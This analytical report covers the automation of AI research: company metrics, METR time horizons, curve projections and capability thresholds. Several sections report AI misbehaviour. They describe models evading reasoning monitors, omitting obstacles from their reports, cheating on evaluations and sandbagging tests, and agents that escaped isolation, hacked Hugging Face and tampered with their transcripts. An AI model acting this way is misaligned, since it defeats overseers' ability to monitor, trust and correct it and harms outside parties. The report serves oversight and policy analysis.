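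The researchers disagreed about whether the path to full automation is continuous. Most of those at leading companies thought the path was fairly clear and that incremental improvements would be enough. The academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Even if they are right, there would not necessarily be more warning, because progress could stall until someone finds the missing idea, and full automation could then come suddenly.

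In fifteen interviews, researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can already produce many ideas. A doctoral student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, whereas models tend to learn what is typical. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the valuable ones.

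One researcher at a leading company thought that automation is already happening and will look like a gradual increase in the supply of labour, rather than arriving when somebody gets self-improvement to work. An academic expected a harder push at the end, when people become the bottleneck and companies try to remove them "by all means".

The sample is too small and selective to show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues found participants through papers, workshops and personal recommendations, and used an AI model to categorize their answers. Researchers at leading companies see recent progress more closely, but some participants noted that these companies also attract believers and have commercial reasons to exaggerate. The interviews are also a year old.

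When asked which milestones would matter, participants named coding ability most often, in eight interviews. AI systems have since taken over most of the coding at Anthropic. Participants in three interviews instead named a large gain in researchers' productivity, and one suggested a tenfold gain. Under the bottleneck formula, a tenfold gain requires AI to do at least 90% of the work, so that milestone would leave far less time to act.

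## What the measurements of 2025 and 2026 show

The interviewed researchers named coding ability most often as a milestone, and it is also the part of AI research with the longest record of measurements. Anthropic has figures from early 2025 onwards on how much of its code Claude wrote, and in September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI published broader data on AI's role in their research. The two companies count different things and each assesses itself, so the little evidence from outsiders deserves extra weight.

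### Anthropic: shares of the code and of the research

The older series counts the lines of code that Anthropic's staff merge into its production codebase. Claude's share of those lines rose from low single digits to over 80%. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and other software generated some of the rest. Its leaders have estimated Claude's share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

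Lines of code are a poor measure of automation, though. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that code, the other 20% would be 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. People wrote less than that, because Claude's share is above 80% and they did not write all of the rest. Still, Claude's share could have risen this far without people writing much less code than before. Claude also does some work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 it made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

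Anthropic's newer series, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, covers research work as well as code. It uses Epoch AI's scale of automation levels (AL), which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The table gives the levels and the shares for August 2026.

| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's AI research |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | AI alone, with no person in the loop | None |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
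| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large chunks under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | AI does less than this, or nothing | Under 10% |

In February the share that Claude led was under 1%. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system at AL5 would have to identify the problem itself, decide what work was needed, then develop, test and deploy a solution.

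Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Whether Claude led or collaborated depends on how closely somebody directed it, which these records may not show well. A small change in trust can also move a lot of work from AL3 to AL4. For example, a researcher who used to approve every step of an experiment might now read only the result, perhaps because the latest model makes slightly fewer mistakes. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the 26% the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figure seems to me better evidence of who does the work than of how fast the work goes.

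Anthropic measures speed partly by surveying its staff. The fourfold gain mentioned earlier was the median answer of 130 research employees in March 2026, and the company expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed the argument about AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, which also drew on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the granularity of the questions and their framing, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility of AI research speeding up substantially before full automation.

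Anthropic has tested research judgement more directly. It picked 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

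Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had made a mistake, which favours the models. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the researcher made mistakes in a fifth of all decisions, a model that won 64% of the time on those and 20% of the time on the rest would beat the researcher 29% of the time overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

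### OpenAI: more agents, and people still steering

OpenAI measures how long its agents run, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach still counts as one agent-workday. In mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. eWeek points out that this ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

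Use also varied widely around the average. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, while one in ten used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's list of the tasks in AI research, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the output.

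That last figure is less reassuring than it seems, because OpenAI measured output in tokens. Deciding to drop a project may take one sentence, while its code runs to thousands of lines, so planning would be a small part of the total even if agents did all of it. The decline of office hours at OpenAI may be more informative. Several teams used to hold them for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but fewer people now come, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers presumably stop asking their colleagues only when the agents' answers are good enough.

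OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments per person. The number in August was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown considerably, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. So agents completed fewer than half of these successful tasks alone, and an even smaller share of all tasks of this length, since some failed. If agents succeeded at 60% of all such tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 30% without help.

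OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on more complex tasks. Agents can succeed more often without becoming reliable on longer tasks. Suppose success rises from 82% to 86% on half-hour tasks, from 60% to 70% on two-hour tasks and from 35% to 50% on six-hour tasks. Agents have improved at every length, but half-hour tasks are still the only ones they complete at least 80% of the time.

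The success rates may also understate how much the agents have improved. Researchers now hand over more complex tasks than they did in January, and two tasks that each take a person four hours can differ a lot in difficulty.

### Why METR's time horizons stopped being readable

METR's time horizons are the best-known measurement by an outsider. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives models the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which each model has a 50% chance of success. Anthropic cites horizons of four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The horizon's doubling time has shortened from about seven months to about four.

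METR then estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least" 16 hours, which it said was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. It now regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs to see it fail at enough tasks. If only six tasks took people longer than 16 hours, a model that completed four and one that completed three might differ only by luck, yet their estimated horizons could be many hours apart. The main outside series therefore provided only a lower bound in the same half-year in which the share of research that Claude led at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26%.

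Adding longer tasks would solve only part of this problem. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post from inside the project, acknowledges that METR's metric does not define long horizons very sharply. For example, a horizon of one working month might mean the first project a new employee would do. The tasks at the time were also well scoped and easy to score, unlike choosing a research question.

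If horizons kept doubling every four months from Opus 4.6's twelve hours, they would reach a working month (167 hours) around mid-2027. At the older pace of doubling every seven months, they would reach it in spring 2028. The post advises against extrapolating much beyond one-month horizons, because by then AI would probably be automating significant parts of AI research and speeding up the trend.

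### Two papers the agents could not write

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research that came with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got each question, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, and open access to the web. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike any it has processed before. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

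One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. But the agents handled the engineering adequately. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments without help, except that Kirgis and colleagues had to patch one bug in the software around the model. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve.

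The agents' first ideas were reasonable too, and resembled the ones the authors had started with. The agents went wrong later. The one on the personas question had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours based on small or artificial tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded it, called this a "huge leap". Neither agent ever started over, although each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

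The agents left so much computing power unused that having more would probably not have helped. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool, most of the same failures recurred. The difference was that this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for testing its best idea at scale.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that a machine had written them, and had their own views on how to answer the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. These problems limit how far the result generalises to other questions or newer models, but they don't cast doubt on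 the rejections, since the papers were poor by any standard and broke the conference's page limit.

Anthropic's own experiment with open-ended research went much better. The company had agents study how well a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the possible gain in about a week, while the agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents could tell as they worked whether they were getting closer. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

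How much the rejections matter for automation depends on what kind of work advances AI. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is already good at. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of frontier development needs open-ended research and how much consists of improving a known score. If Anthropic is right, agents that would fail at open-ended research could still do most of the work of building their successors.

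The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that could see only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds, that copy never recommended acceptance, and its objections largely matched those of the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats. If a model can recognise bad research more reliably than it can avoid producing it, developers could use its verdicts as a training signal, and its judgement might then improve quickly. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but cannot confirm it, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

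### A curve through 1% and 26%

The simplest way to extend Anthropic's index forward is to use the same S-shape as METR's model of automation, with time in place of effective compute. The ratio of led work to all other work then grows by a constant factor each month. That ratio was about 1 to 99 in February, taking "under 1%" as 1%, and 26 to 74 in August. This is a 35-fold rise in six months, or a factor of 1.81 a month.

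*months from August = ln(target ratio ÷ 0.351) ÷ ln(1.81)*

Here 0.351 is the August ratio, 26 ÷ 74. The target ratio is 1 for a 50% share, 9 for 90%, and 99 for 99%, which gives 1.8 months, about 5.5 months, and about 9.5 months respectively. Claude would lead 50% of Anthropic's AI research in October 2026, 90% around the end of January 2027, and 99% by June 2027.

This is not a forecast, because two points cannot determine the shape of a curve and the first is known only approximately. The table shows the results under other assumptions that fit the published figures equally well.

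| Curve through the two values | Months to 50% | Months to 90% | Months to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve starting at 1% | 1.8 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| S-curve starting at 0.1% | 1.1 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Straight line starting at 1% | 5.8 | 15.4 | 17.5 |
| S-curve that levels off at 50% | Never | Never | Never |

The last row would apply if half the work needed the kind of judgement that the agents lacked in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. Up to August, that row would have looked much like the first.

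August appears to be the latest month for which Anthropic has published a value. The company plans to publish the index regularly, so the two projections can soon be checked against new values. The S-curve starting at 1% gives 39% for September and 53% for October, while the straight line gives 30% and 34%. Values for those two months would help rule out one of the projections, but they wouldn't show whether the rise will later level off.

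A change in the mix of work can also move an index that weights work by volume. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 units of research work. If staff find Claude-led work cheap and commission three times as much of it, and other work stays the same, Claude leads 78 of 152 units. The index would rise from 26% to 51% even though Claude had not learned to lead any new kind of task. The index could also fall if people took up new work that only they could do.

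AL4 still includes a human supervisor. Suppose that supervising a task takes a tenth of the time a person would once have needed to do it. With Claude leading 99% of the work, people would still supply about 11% of the original labour, and by the bottleneck formula research could go at most nine times as fast as without AI. Removing the people would stop every project that was waiting for its next prompt, so this level of automation would fall far short of Cotra's test, which requires that firing the technical staff slow research by less than a quarter.

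The supervision behind an AL4 rating may shrink without changing the index. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. One automated monitor checks their actions beforehand, and another flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person. These are safety checks rather than research supervision, but they suggest how little of the agents' work people can read. The share at AL5 would be a better guide to full automation, but it is zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Its first rise above zero would probably be a stronger sign of progress toward full automation than another doubling of the share at AL4.

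### Has AI research passed Davidson's 20% mark?

Davidson's 20% mark refers to what AI could do, and on that definition AI research has very probably passed it. Agents now do all the engineering for a conference paper unaided, and companies rarely give AI more work than it can do. Kwa's model for METR already assumed a share of 25% to 50% in January 2026. Some doubt remains because Davidson weights tasks by pay, and the tasks people still do include the judgement for which companies pay senior researchers most.

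Measured by use, whether AI has passed 20% depends on how supervision is counted. Anthropic's figure is 26%, and on the S-curve it would have passed 20% around the end of July. But if supervisors still spend a quarter of the time that the work would once have taken, AI has replaced only 19.5% of the labour. The share is lower still if the tasks that AI leads also pay less than average.

The led tasks leave out a larger group, 64% of the work, in which Claude collaborates. If collaboration saves a third of the human time on that work, it adds 21 points and brings the total to about 41%. By the bottleneck formula, the speed-up is then at most 1.7, which is within the range of 1.4 to 2 that technical workers reported to METR. The one-third is a guess, so the agreement proves little, but it shows that a modest speed-up is compatible with having passed the mark by a wide margin.

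The share of output is the hardest to judge. Claude's share of merged lines passed 20% long ago, but no company publishes how many of its model improvements it credits to AI. The pace of progress gives only indirect evidence. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not by enough to accelerate progress much. He considers an upward bend in benchmark results the clearest sign of acceleration. The Epoch Capabilities Index bent upwards in early 2024, before AI did much of the research, and has stayed close to that newer trend up to September 2026.

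An early ramp would look like this on Davidson's model too. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a summary of his argument, uses the coding model Codex as its example of early AI that speeds up progress only a little. The start of the ramp is hard to date. By Kwa's estimate, the 20% mark was reached by January 2026, but if only led work counts, after subtracting supervision, Anthropic had still not reached it in August. That gap of at least seven months would be almost a third of a two-year ramp. Davidson gave a 20% chance that the ramp would be shorter than two years.

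## Company thresholds as alarms

Publishing the share of work that is automated has no consequences by itself, because nobody has agreed in advance how high is too high. Companies try to settle that beforehand with capability thresholds. A company describes a dangerous level of ability before any model has it, tests each new model against the description, and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches that level. OpenAI first published its scheme, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI tests models before deployment, and if it finds the risk unacceptable, it delays the release or adds safeguards until the risk is lower. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both include capability levels for AI research.

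Such a promise could save decision makers much of the time they would otherwise spend arguing over what a signal means. How much warning it gives depends on where the company sets the threshold.

### A share of the work or a speed-up

OpenAI has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version of its framework, a model is at "High" if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would accept as a sign of this either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or a sustained increase in the pace of progress. The pace would have to be fast enough to make an improvement as large as the step from its o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time such a step took in 2024, and it would have to last several months.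 Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that METR was still judging models against this version in June 2026.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

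Anthropic used to have an early threshold for AI systems that could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. The policy it adopted in February 2026 instead describes systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. For AI research, Anthropic's working test is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

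The table shows where these levels fall in the earlier example, where the automated share rises steadily from zero to 100% over five years and AI works 100 times as fast as people.

| Level | What it describes | Months left before full automation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Extra labour (here, a speed-up of 1.6) | 37 |
| Anthropic, current | A doubling of progress | 30 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | A doubling of progress | 30 |
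| OpenAI, Critical, by pace | A fivefold speed-up | 12 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | All of a research team's work | 0 |

The figure of 1.6 for OpenAI's High level is a rough estimate. Giving every researcher an assistant doubles the labour, which produces 62% more research with Davidson's exponent of 0.7. A research engineer can't replace a senior researcher's judgement, so the real speed-up is probably smaller, and the level would come even earlier. The twelve months for Critical fall to about nine if OpenAI waits three months to see whether the pace lasts.

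A company could also automate all of its research without reaching a level defined by speed-up, a flaw the table doesn't show. If experiments that cannot be shortened take up 30% of a project's time, the pace of progress doubles only 17 months before full automation and never becomes five times as fast. If they take up half the time, the pace never quite doubles. Levels defined by the share of work automated avoid this problem, but Google DeepMind's automation level is so demanding that reaching it would amount to full or nearly full automation.

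The same is true of OpenAI's Critical level if the superhuman research agent appears first. High is therefore the only level in OpenAI's scheme that dependably gives advance warning. Almost all the progress from a good assistant to a laboratory that hardly needs its people falls between High and Critical.

### The rating of GPT-6.2 Astra

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the release, OpenAI rated Astra High for AI self-improvement and Sol below High. Astra was the first model it had released at that level. Both models were at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

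The assessment used five tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new system cards at length, goes through them on his blog, thezvi. OpenAI had already run the same tests on its previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how they work.

In the first test, the model gets code and logs from 41 failed experiments at OpenAI and has to find the bugs. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI described this as below its "indicative threshold" for High, so the threshold must have been between 33 and 41 bugs. With so few tasks, each bug is worth 2.4 percentage points.

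Another test is to write a kernel (a small program that does one calculation as fast as possible) for OpenAI's own chips. OpenAI calls these two tests the initial stage and the other three the secondary stage.

The NanoGPT test measures whether a model can shorten the training of a small language model on a single chip:

*score = (original training time − new training time) ÷ original training time*

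The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means training runs about 3.6 times as fast as at the start. The scale compresses large gains, because a rise from 50% to 75% means going from twice the original speed to four times. Mowshowitz calls GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement on this test a huge jump and takes it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from slightly helpful to very helpful. When OpenAI reported the result for GPT-6 Astra, it had cautioned that tuning a small training run does not show that a model could design and operate a full-scale one.

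For PostTrainBench Lite, the model has five hours and one chip to improve a small, openly available language model by training it further:

*score = (result − untrained starting model) ÷ (reference model − untrained starting model)*

"Untrained" here means without the further training, which the reference version has already had. If the starting model gets 20% on a set of mathematics problems, the reference 70% and the agent's version 55%, the agent scores 0.7. The agent scores zero if another AI system judges that it cheated, for example by training on the test questions. The fifth test has 72 machine-learning competition problems.

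These tests suit the definition of High fairly well, since a research engineer spends much of the week on this sort of work. But each test supplies a bug to find or a number to improve, and none requires the model to decide which question deserves a month of computing power or when to abandon a method. The agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues failed at those decisions. OpenAI also defined the level by how much more its researchers get done with the model than they did in 2024, which the tests cannot measure. Mowshowitz considers the tests insufficient by themselves but good enough when combined with what staff see in daily use.

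Astra and Sol show how much a threshold depends on the choice of test. Mowshowitz found the gap between the two models very small on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, even though they fell on opposite sides of the High threshold. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol comes within half a point of Astra on one coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. For that kind of work, a laboratory could run about five copies of Sol for the price of one Astra. A threshold that rates one model at a time does not account for how many copies a company can afford, even though output per chip mattered more than the range of tasks in Tadepalli's model of AI research.

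### When the alarm reached the public

On 3 September, OpenAI published its assessment that GPT-6 Astra was below the High threshold. It released a model that reached High 75 days later, and outsiders got no update in between. The earlier card did give some warning, because it reported a score of 32 out of 41, which is close to the top of the test. Anyone who read it closely could have expected one of the next few models to pass.

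People inside OpenAI may have known for longer. The company used the GPT-6.2 models internally before releasing them, and internal use is what speeds up research. OpenAI calls Astra the first model at High that it is "deploying externally", which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached High earlier. It compares the new Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol but the new Astra with September's GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that any version of Astra in between stayed inside the company. When a company announces that a model has crossed a threshold only on releasing it, the public can learn of the crossing weeks or months late.

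The safeguards that came with the rating address two dangers. A model that does research could corrupt it, for instance by changing evaluation results, producing unsuitable training data or misleading researchers about an experiment. The corrupted work might pass every check and damage the safety measures of later models. A research agent might also obtain passwords or a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run without permission. OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and tightened the containment of internal training and testing.

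Many of these controls were already in place. GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity in September, and OpenAI had responded with isolated environments, encrypted model files, monitoring of every action and an alignment test that a model had to pass before staff could use it. The self-improvement rating therefore seems to have led OpenAI to extend existing controls more than to add new ones. OpenAI did not hold the model back. Mowshowitz judged that the steps "are not nothing" but would probably not be enough if it mattered most.

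He had particular reason to worry about the monitoring. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading the systems that read a model's written reasoning, and it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. When researchers use a model to run experiments, such omissions make its reports a less reliable basis for their next decisions.

### Anthropic's doubling test

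Before Anthropic can declare its threshold crossed, it has to establish that progress has become about twice as fast and that AI is the reason.

The company measures the pace by plotting its successive models on a capability index like Epoch AI's and looking for a bend in the line. Suppose the score has been rising by 15 points a year and then starts to rise by 30. After two months the score is only 2.5 points above the old trend, a difference that one unusually good model could produce. After six months it is 7.5 points above. A real doubling might therefore go on for half a year before anyone could distinguish it from luck, and the company would need more time to find the cause.

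Finding the cause of a faster pace is harder. If the pace doubled from 15 points a year to 30, but extra staff and computing power alone would have raised it to 24, then AI multiplied progress by only 30 ÷ 24, or 1.25. Nobody can observe the 24, so Anthropic has to estimate it, partly by asking the people behind each advance how much AI helped them.

When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its models had begun to improve faster than their earlier trend. After interviewing the researchers involved, the company attributed the identifiable gains to human work. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but said it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. It also relied on staff experience that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. Outsiders can't check the interviews because the advances are secret.

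The bend also has a less alarming possible explanation. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so its faster progress may partly reflect catching up, with more resources and a different focus. A company that is catching up will show a steeper line than the field as a whole.

Staff surveys do not settle the matter either. The median answer in Anthropic's March survey was a fourfold gain in productivity. If 30% of a project's time goes to experiments that AI cannot shorten, and everything else goes four times as fast, research speeds up by a factor of:

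*1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 4) ≈ 2.1*

That is just above the threshold. If experiments take half the time, the result is 1.6, well below it. If people's true gain is twofold instead of fourfold, the first figure falls to about 1.5. The same staff, using the same model, can be above or below the threshold depending on a quantity that no company publishes.

### Seven months in cybersecurity

Only cybersecurity shows how long OpenAI takes to get from High to Critical. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6* recounts that GPT-5.3-Codex became the company's first model at High in that field in February 2026. In early August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical for the coming GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later. Getting from High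 to Critical took about seven months, and the public had roughly four weeks' notice before the release.

Seven months after GPT-6.2 Astra's rating would be June 2027. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, sixteen months after the rating. The cybersecurity interval is a poor basis for choosing between these dates, because the distance between two levels depends entirely on how the company defined them.

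A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal alone. An evaluator can see within hours whether an attack works. When OpenAI worried that GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on an existing benchmark might reflect answers in its training data, it built a new test from 20 newer flaws. In trials by OpenAI's experts, the model broke out of a protected browser and took full control of a protected operating system. Research judgement takes much longer to check, which is a reason to expect the second interval to be longer.

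The feedback loop, however, suggests a shorter gap between the levels, because a model at High for self-improvement speeds up work on its successor, while a model that is good at hacking does little to produce a better hacker. Some of the cybersecurity experience should carry over regardless, because the company and its pace of releases are the same. OpenAI can introduce several models in seven months, and any of them could cross the threshold. A government that assumed two years between the levels would be ignoring the only precedent.

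The August announcement is also worth copying because OpenAI gave notice before it had finished testing, by reporting that it could not *rule out* Critical. In September, when GPT-6 Astra came close to High for self-improvement, the only notice OpenAI gave was the score in the system card.

### The companies as their own judges

Every threshold described so far has the same weakness: the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the model has crossed it. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, and the leadership then decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. Test scores are only indicative, so a company can use its judgement to decide either way. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (February 2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under its existing safeguards, but thought the company's process for making such decisions was "breaking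 down" and not on track to get the right answer for Opus 5.

The companies can answer that they have declared levels crossed even when doing so was inconvenient. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical although Irregular, a security company that tested it, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI also delayed parts of the model's development and release. Both companies let outsiders test models before release. In June, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not enable fully automated AI research and was below Critical for self-improvement.

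But METR reached that conclusion without a usable measurement. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. Its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR could still be right that the model was far from Critical, because general experience of a model's work is also evidence. But such an outside check would be least reliable near the threshold, where a decision depends on small differences.

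A model that recognises a test could also perform below its ability. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to do this, it was able to underperform without detection, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz suspects that it held back on biological questions, where OpenAI found little progress but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. Nobody has shown that a model held back on tests of AI research. The companies also have a safeguard there that they lack in biology, because they use the models for real AI research every day and would notice if a model failed the tests but did excellent work.

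The tests and the levels also change. OpenAI introduced its current self-improvement tests with the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol because models were nearing the maximum score on one old test and another turned out to contain problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. These are good reasons to replace the tests, but outsiders lose a continuous record just as scores approach the top. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change publicly and to make it only if overall risk did not meaningfully increase.

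Anthropic has gone further. In February 2026 it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if it could not provide the safeguards that a threshold required. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It now publishes regular risk reports, which give outsiders such as METR more to examine than a pass or fail result. The argument about competitors is serious, but it is strongest when AI research is speeding up and a company that paused would lose its lead. Crossing the doubling threshold would also matter most then, and Anthropic's policy no longer guarantees that the company would pause.

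## What governments and outsiders can see

AI companies see their own research being automated before outsiders do, and in more detail. Warning time passes while staff start using a new model, the company measures how much of the work it does and decides what to disclose, and outsiders check the figures, if they can get access. A minister or regulator then has to believe the figures, which takes more time.

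### Use before release

Companies increasingly use their strongest models in their own laboratories for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. According to Inc. Russia, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, warned the Prime Minister of this in a November 2026 letter. AISI concluded that governments could learn what AI can really do only after a considerable delay.

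The delay between internal use and public release is hard to measure because companies seldom publish when their staff start using a model. As a rough guide, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023.

A fixed delay puts outsiders further behind as research gets faster. In the earlier five-year example, research is running at five times its starting speed twelve months before full automation. Outsiders who judge by released models, and get each one four months after the staff, see that speed with eight months left. Postponing a release for safety reasons widens the gap unless the company also stops using the model internally, because the staff keep benefiting from it while outsiders wait.

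A company can also be slow to find out what its own systems are doing. In July 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI concluded, on 20 July, that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

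The agents also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Anthropic's automation index and OpenAI's success rates both depend on automated readings of internal records, so agents that alter their records could distort these measurements as well as hide an attack. There is no evidence that this has happened to either measurement.

### Fourteen indicators

A laboratory that wanted to give early warning could track many indicators. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose fourteen, ten of which concern how much research AI does or how fast it advances. They do not rank the indicators by timing. The order in the table follows mainly from the bottleneck formula, which implies that work shifts from people to AI well before the pace of research changes much.

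| Indicator | When it would probably move | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Early | Staff log work under the wrong heading |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | Early | The company buys chips for other reasons |
| Computing power used to run AI on internal work | Early | The company reclassifies what it runs |
| Scores on tests of AI research | Early | Test questions leak into the training data |
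| Staff estimates of their own productivity | Early | People misjudge how much AI helps |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | In steps, as managers change the rules | Approval becomes a formality |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Late | Staff report an AI's choice as their own |
| AI alone compared with people using AI | Late | The chosen tasks favour one side |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Late | The company hires or fires for other reasons |
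| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Late | Developers train for that particular test |

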